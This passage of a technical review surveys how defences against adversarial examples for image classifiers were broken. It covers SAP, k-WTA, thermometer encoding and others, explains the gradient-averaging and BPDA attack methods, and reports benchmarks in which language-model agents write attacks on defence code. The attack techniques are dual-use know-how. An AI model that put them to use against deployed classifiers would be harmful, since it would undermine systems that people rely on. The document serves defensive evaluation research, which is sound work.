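The two papers differ on how thoroughly SAP was originally tested. Athalye and colleagues write that Dhillon and colleagues evaluated SAP "only" with a single step in the gradient direction, and that a gradient from one random draw is ineffective. But the SAP paper derives the attacker's best single step as the sign of the gradient averaged over random draws, which is the idea behind EOT, and estimates this average from 100 draws. It also reports a test with 1,000 draws and the iterative attack in the table above.

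The criticism is therefore inaccurate as worded, but the tests were still much too weak. The iterative attack took one step for each 1/255 of the budget, so it had only four steps at 4/255. It left even the original network with 31.0% accuracy, whereas 20 steps of PGD at the same budget left Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' undefended network with 0.2%. Accuracy also kept falling as the number of draws increased, so the smaller numbers had not given the attacker a good estimate of the gradient.

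Dhillon and colleagues put most of their computation into making a single step more precise. One step with 1,000 draws took about six hours for 512 images on eight graphics cards. An attack with 100 steps and 10 draws per step needs the same number of gradients but can change direction as the image changes, and the errors in successive steps partly cancel. (Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps across the defences in their study.)

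### Turning the randomness off

An attacker may be able to skip the averaging and use the original network's gradient. SAP preserves the mean of each activation, so in a linear network the average gradient over the random draws would exactly equal the original network's gradient. In a real network the two differ, but the original gradient is still a good guide, which explains the last row of Dhillon and colleagues' results.

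Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, tested this shortcut against SAP, Gaussian noise and "defensive dropout", which keeps dropout on at test time. For all three, computing gradients with the randomness switched off worked about as well as averaging 10 random gradients. Targeted attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 succeeded every time.

Even against weaker attacks, defensive dropout gained little robustness for the accuracy it lost. With a dropout rate of 0.7, accuracy on clean images fell from 79.2% to 76.0%, while the share of PGD attacks that failed, averaged over several budgets, rose from 29.2% to 32.6%. SAP barely changed either number, but Wang and colleagues applied it only between two of the last layers, which made it much milder than SAP-100.

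They were also promoting a rival defence, which switches at random between separately trained copies of parts of the network. This defence has no single original network for an attacker to use instead, and switching off its randomness weakened the attack. PGD produced the attacker's chosen label 51.1% of the time at 8/255. The defence's own designers reported that figure, and the attack was targeted, so it probably overstates the protection.

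### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, removed the randomness and kept the preference for large activations. Their rule, k-WTA, replaces the usual activation function in every layer:

$$\phi_k(h)_j=\begin{cases}h_j & \text{if } h_j \text{ is one of the } k \text{ largest entries of } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The number $k$ is a fixed share of the layer, and a share of one tenth gave the best robustness. The rule has no rescaling step, and the network trains with it from the start. For small shares, Xiao and colleagues began with a larger one and reduced it gradually, training for two more epochs after each reduction.

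With $k=2$, the activations 4, 3, 2.99 and 1 become 4, 3, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third activation to 3.01, the output becomes 4, 0, 3.01 and 0. The next layer then receives a very different input, which can set off further jumps in later layers. A ReLU's slope changes suddenly at zero, but its output doesn't jump.

Xiao and colleagues intended this effect. They describe k-WTA as a function that "purposely invalidates the neural network model's gradient", and asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated". They proved that in a wide layer with random weights, even a small change in the input's direction almost always changes which activations are kept. Training still works because a small change to the weights changes which activations are kept for only a few training images at a time, so the total loss changes fairly smoothly.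 The theory explains why an attacker's gradients are poor, but it gives no reason to expect adversarial examples to be farther from the original inputs.

They also knew about the attacks on earlier defences and argued that k-WTA would survive them. Averaging over random draws works on random defences, but k-WTA is not random. BPDA needs a smooth substitute, and they knew of none for k-WTA and argued that the errors of any substitute would build up from layer to layer.

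The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 under their most effective attack at 0.031, next to the accuracy that Tramèr and colleagues later measured at 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Xiao and colleagues | Robust accuracy, Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| k-WTA, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
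| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Adversarial training was therefore much worse with k-WTA than without it. As with ME-Net, k-WTA probably weakened the attack that generates the training examples.

Xiao and colleagues checked for gradient masking by transferring adversarial examples from an independently trained copy of the network. They found it reassuring that these examples did less damage than the white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reply that two copies trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally, so transferred examples often fail. Transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robustness below about 50%. The original white-box attacks were also short, with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts.

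### Averaging over nearby points

Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of ordinary PGD. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the correct class's lead over the runner-up along a random direction, and found that it stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, all within changes of 0.1% to the input. A gradient describes only one of these plateaus, but the attacker's budget of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range, covers many.

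At that larger scale, the loss still has a trend. Suppose that along some direction the loss jumps up by 0.03 at intervals of 0.001 and falls by 0.01 between jumps. The gradient is −10 almost everywhere, so an attacker who follows it to increase the loss would go backwards. The attacker can find the right direction by comparing the loss at two distant points. The loss at a distance of 0.03 ahead is 1.2 higher than at 0.03 behind, an average slope of +20.

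In many dimensions, the attacker can do the same with random changes $\delta$, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average loss around the image, $L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_\delta L(x+\delta)$, is smooth even if $L$ has jumps, and its gradient depends only on values of the loss:

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\frac{L(x+\delta)-L(x-\delta)}{2\sigma^2}\,\delta\right].$$

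Tramèr and colleagues used 100 steps with $\sigma=8/255$, and each step used 20,000 nearby points in pairs on opposite sides of the image. A large number makes sense because each pair measures the slope along only one direction in a 3,072-dimensional space. If the loss were linear at this scale, 10,000 pairs would give the right sign for a typical pixel value about 96% of the time.

The paper is unclear about how to estimate gradients. The text proposes using differences in the loss, as above, but the formula averages the network's own gradients at the nearby points. The two methods agree when the loss is smooth but can differ when it has jumps. In the one-dimensional example, averaging gradients would still give −10.

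A later test suggests that averaging gradients also works on real k-WTA networks. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran PGD on the loss averaged over 2,000 nearby points. On 100 images, accuracy was 67% under the original type of attack and 9% under the averaged one, which had not fully converged. Two automatic versions of PGD without averaging left accuracy at 35% and 28%. Backpropagating through the averaged loss gives the mean gradient, so the success of this attack means that the slopes between the jumps probably contain much of the trend. Pintor and colleagues also found a software error in the original type of attack. For 23% of the images, it passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that was not adversarial.

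Averaging defeats SAP and k-WTA for much the same reason. SAP adds noise by changing the network between runs, so the attacker averages over random draws at the same image. k-WTA's network is fixed, but its response is jagged, so the attacker averages over nearby images. As with random image filters, the classifier still recognises most clean images, so its output must depend mainly on a steadier component, which averaging reveals.

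Xiao and colleagues also reported a large gain against transferred examples. On PGD examples made on a VGG19, their ordinarily trained k-WTA network kept 62.6% accuracy and the ReLU network 18.9%. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, did not find this gain with a ResNet-56 and a different substitute model. Under a version of PGD with momentum, accuracy was 38.4% without the defence and 38.5% with it. When the attacker trained the substitute on labels obtained by querying the defended network, k-WTA did about the same as no defence or slightly worse in almost all cases. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the slightly worse results to their k-WTA network's lower clean accuracy. It was 5.3 points below the undefended network's, a gap they blame on differences between two software libraries.

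## What the failures have in common and how defences are tested now

SAP and k-WTA both looked strong because attackers found their gradients hard to use. Athalye and colleagues had already found this pattern among the defence papers accepted in 2018 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They selected the papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof and attacked each defence under the norm and budget its designers had chosen.

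### Nine defences from one conference

| Defence | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 5% |
| Image filters (Guo and colleagues) | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet, 0.005 (Euclidean, per pixel value) | 0% |
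| SAP | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, 0.005 (Euclidean, per pixel value) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 15% |

Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken.

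LID differs from the other methods. It detects adversarial examples using the distances from an image to its neighbours, and the researchers who proposed it did not intend it as a defence. It missed adversarial examples that fooled the classifier with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. The attack did not use the detector's gradients, so its success alone does not show that LID obfuscated them.

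Cascade adversarial training shows that a defence can be tested honestly and still be weak. It is related to Mądry and colleagues' method but takes less computation, and it trains partly on adversarial examples made in advance on another network. Its designers tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack and claimed only 16% accuracy under attack, which Athalye and colleagues could barely lower. Ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 70% accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

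Most designers of the broken defences made the same mistake. When an attack failed, they concluded that there were no adversarial examples near the original input, but the attack had searched badly and missed them.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it, so it has probably become stuck.
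- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. The white-box attacker has all the black-box attacker's information and more, and could run the same attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so any image the classifier still gets right is a failure of the search.
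- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random changes mostly cancel out, so if 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example, a working gradient attack should have found one too.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.03, so true robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the budget grows.

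The original results for random resizing had shown the first sign, and those for SAP and Defense-GAN had shown the second. But all five signs come from comparing the results of attacks, so they reveal masking only when it changes how the attacks compare. If masking makes every attack somewhat less effective, the iterative attack still beats the single-step one and larger budgets still do more damage, so none of the signs appears.

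Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a clean result as proof that a defence did not mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that used the list in this way, and give a counterexample. Parametric noise injection (PNI) adds random noise to the weights or activations of an adversarially trained network:

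$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha_i\,\eta .$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise scaled to the spread of the values in the layer, and its strength $\alpha_i$ is learned during training. The PNI paper had reported none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues used PNI to train ten ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes and six vision transformers on all 1,000. All 16 were more accurate than the same kind of network without noise under ten steps of ordinary PGD, but less accurate when the attack averaged its gradients over random draws, as in EOT. At 4/255, a ResNet-50 without noise had 50.94% accuracy. One with noise in its weights had 60.60% under ordinary PGD but 44.50% when the attacker averaged 25 draws at each step.

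PGD did more damage than FGSM to all 16 networks, so the first warning sign was absent. For the other four signs, Popovic and colleagues relied on the original PNI paper instead of repeating the checks on their own networks, which makes their counterexample slightly weaker than they suggest. They recommend adding an attack with EOT to the list, and accept that the longer list could still miss some cases. EOT would not help with a network such as k-WTA, which is discontinuous but has no randomness to average over.

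### When an added defence weakens adversarial training

The result for PNI is worse than a failure to help, because the noise left adversarially trained networks less robust than adversarial training alone. As with ME-Net and k-WTA, the cause probably lies in the attack that generates the training examples. If $\delta_A$ is the perturbation that attack $A$ finds, training lowers the left-hand side of

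$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta,x+\delta_A,y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

whereas robustness depends on the right-hand side. With a good attack, the two are close. If the added defence spoils the attack's gradients, $\delta_A$ is far from the worst case, and the network learns to resist only the easy perturbations that the attack happens to find. It should then behave more like an ordinary network, with higher accuracy on clean images and lower accuracy under a proper attack. All 16 PNI networks changed in both ways.

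Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, is an earlier and larger example. Its designers, including Ian Goodfellow, wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that he and his colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Ordinary PGD cannot work on digits that switch between zero and one, so they built a special attack. They used seven steps of it for adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031. Adversarial training without the encoding reaches 47%.

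In their own results, adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, so the supposedly stronger white-box attack was missing many such examples. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the 80% accuracy, then attacked the same network with the BPDA ramp that had broken the encoding without adversarial training. Accuracy fell to 30%, 17 points lower than with adversarial training alone. They explain that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and could not adapt to a stronger one.

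Training against the BPDA attack might restore the lost robustness, but there is little reason to expect it to outperform adversarial training without the encoding, since the encoding gave no measurable protection on its own.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Only four of the nine defences in the 2018 study had complete public code, whereas Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for every defence they examined.

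To find out whether better testing had produced better defences, they chose thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each to illustrate a different idea. They reported the results for all thirteen, not only for those they broke. Every defence was much less robust than claimed, and most were no more robust than a baseline model without the defence. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

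The 2018 study had needed new techniques such as BPDA, but these attacks used only published tools. They were also consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the designers lacked a good method rather than good tools. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attack papers are partly responsible, because they usually describe only the attack that worked and not how the attackers found it. Their own paper therefore also reports their first guesses and failed attempts.

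The same problems came up repeatedly, and most of the defences illustrate more than one:

| Problem in the original test | Remedy | Defences (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| The attack left out part of the defence or included unnecessary terms | Attack the whole defence, or something close to it | 7 |
| The attack treated every component as equally important | Find the one or two parts that matter and target them | 6 |
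| The attack's objective was hard to optimise | Choose an easier one, such as a particular wrong label | 6 |
| A higher loss did not mean a better attack | Use a loss that rises only as the attack improves | 5 |
| The search method or its settings did not suit the loss | Use more steps, more restarts or a search without gradients | 5 |
| Adversarial training used a weak attack | Train with a strong adaptive attack | 3 |

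The fourth problem is that an attack can maximise the wrong objective. Suppose a system rejects any image whose detector score is above 1, and the attacker maximises the classification loss minus the detector score. An image with a loss of 10 and a detector score of 6 gets 4 points, but the system rejects it. An image with a loss of 3 and a detector score of 0.5 gets 2.5 points, although it fools both the classifier and the detector. Even perfect optimisation would favour the first image, so more steps or better gradients do not help.

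Tramèr and colleagues often got past detectors with a different objective. They picked a real image from another class and altered the input until its activations at an inner layer matched that image's. A detector that accepts the real image then has little basis for rejecting the altered input.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" leaves open the possibility that some version of the ideas behind the thirteen defences might improve robustness, but their designers would have to show this with a much stronger adaptive test.

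### Language models as attackers

The conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was easy to justify in 2020, when automation meant running a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack. Agents built on language models can now read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such agents do. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both this benchmark and the 2020 study. The benchmark contains 75 implementations of defences. A Google self-study course, which rewrote published defences to make them easy to analyse, supplied 24, and the other 51 are research code from 46 papers. To find these papers, the researchers narrowed more than 600,000 preprints to 211 with varied defences and public code, but they could not run the code from most of them, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions.

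An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, which is the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and must return altered images within that budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The agent first gets the model to classify an image, then makes the whole calculation differentiable, tries FGSM, and finally extends FGSM to a many-step attack.

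| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*. The 13% is slightly uncertain because the earlier version reports six broken defences in its text but nine in a figure caption. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse than its predecessor on the exercises but better on real code, so success on the exercises doesn't reliably predict success on real defences.

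On the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 models to run correctly, made 22 of them differentiable, found a useful FGSM step for 13 and broke 11. When the gradients were obfuscated, it never found the right fix, even though remedies had been published years earlier. Giving the agents a paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not help much. Part of the difficulty was unrelated to robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that the version does not have.

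A perfect score may also be impossible. Mądry and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, so an attack succeeds only if it brings accuracy below half that, 43.57%. AutoAttack reduces it to 44.04%. Carlini and colleagues deliberately included few adversarially trained models, but even a very good attacker would fail on any that are as robust as this one.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published scores for newer models. Agents have improved a great deal since Opus 4, so current ones would probably score well above 37%. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents with access to more than 30 earlier methods designed new attacks on language models that outperformed the existing ones.

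These results weaken the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but they support the reasoning behind it. Tramèr and colleagues said a fixed procedure could not study each defence and fit the attack to it, and an agent still has to do both to succeed.

### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. It also flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. Ranked by lowest known accuracy, the leading model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a large WideResNet from 2024, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network ranks 79th, with 44.04% robust accuracy. The leading model still uses adversarial training, but its network is much larger and it was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Even so, attacks can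 make it misclassify about one in five of the images that it otherwise classifies correctly.

ImageNet results are lower, although the usual perturbation budget is only 4/255. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack in mid-2024 was 59.64%. *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 survey of RobustBench, gives an average of 46.69% for the 30 ImageNet models listed. The newest models in the survey date from 2024, so the public record seems to have changed little since then.

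*VanillaBench* also measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose. On ImageNet, they are on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same architecture. Only one does better than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary model of any architecture reaches 91%.

Some recent entries add an extra component to an adversarially trained network. MeanSparse, for example, removes small variations of a network's internal features around their means. Another entry adds a block based on differential equations. Both seemed to improve on the original network under AutoAttack, but other attacks removed the gain:

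| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Differential-equation block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The best attack on MeanSparse was a version of PGD with BPDA. The best attack on the differential-equation block included adversarial examples transferred from the network underneath. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate list for that dataset. In every row, the final accuracy is lower than the original network's, though by less than a point in two of them. MeanSparse is applied after training, so it cannot have weakened the attack used in training, as thermometer encoding did. It more likely masked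 some of the gradients and added no robustness.

The mistakes of 2018 are therefore still possible, though correcting them now lowers a defence's score by a few points instead of showing that the whole defence fails. They also show that a good AutoAttack score is not enough to establish how robust a model is. *VanillaBench*, which ranks models by AutoAttack alone, lists the first MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

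### Are white-box tests too strict?

A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep the weights secret and limit how many images each customer can submit. An attacker without the weights cannot run PGD on the model, so a white-box score might greatly understate how well a defence would work in practice. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a broader doubt about whether the standard test measures the right thing.

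The first objection has some merit, and Athalye and colleagues partly allow for it by accepting that a defender may keep some things secret, including the weights. But in the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle, they argue that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and submit queries.

Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences against attackers who did not have the model's weights. Four of the nine, including k-WTA, are also among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke with white-box attacks, so the study shows whether those four help against a weaker attacker. Against an attacker who trained a substitute model by querying the defended one, seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25%.

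The other two did better, which partly supports the objection. Mahmood and colleagues also mention earlier evidence that a little random noise in the input may deter attackers who rely on queries alone. However, their strongest attacker had all of the defender's training data, which a company would not normally share. They repeated the attack with as little as 1% of the data to see how much this mattered for each defence.

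A defender needs both white-box and black-box tests, even if the only realistic attackers are outsiders. Masked gradients may stop a white-box attack but not one built on a substitute model.

White-box robustness is also worth measuring for reasons unrelated to secrecy. RobustBench lists security alongside transfer learning, interpretability and generalisation, among other uses. For security, the white-box score estimates how much protection would remain if the weights leaked. A company can replace a leaked password in minutes, but if its defence depended on secret weights, it would have to train a new model, and adversarial examples made on the old model might still transfer to the new one.
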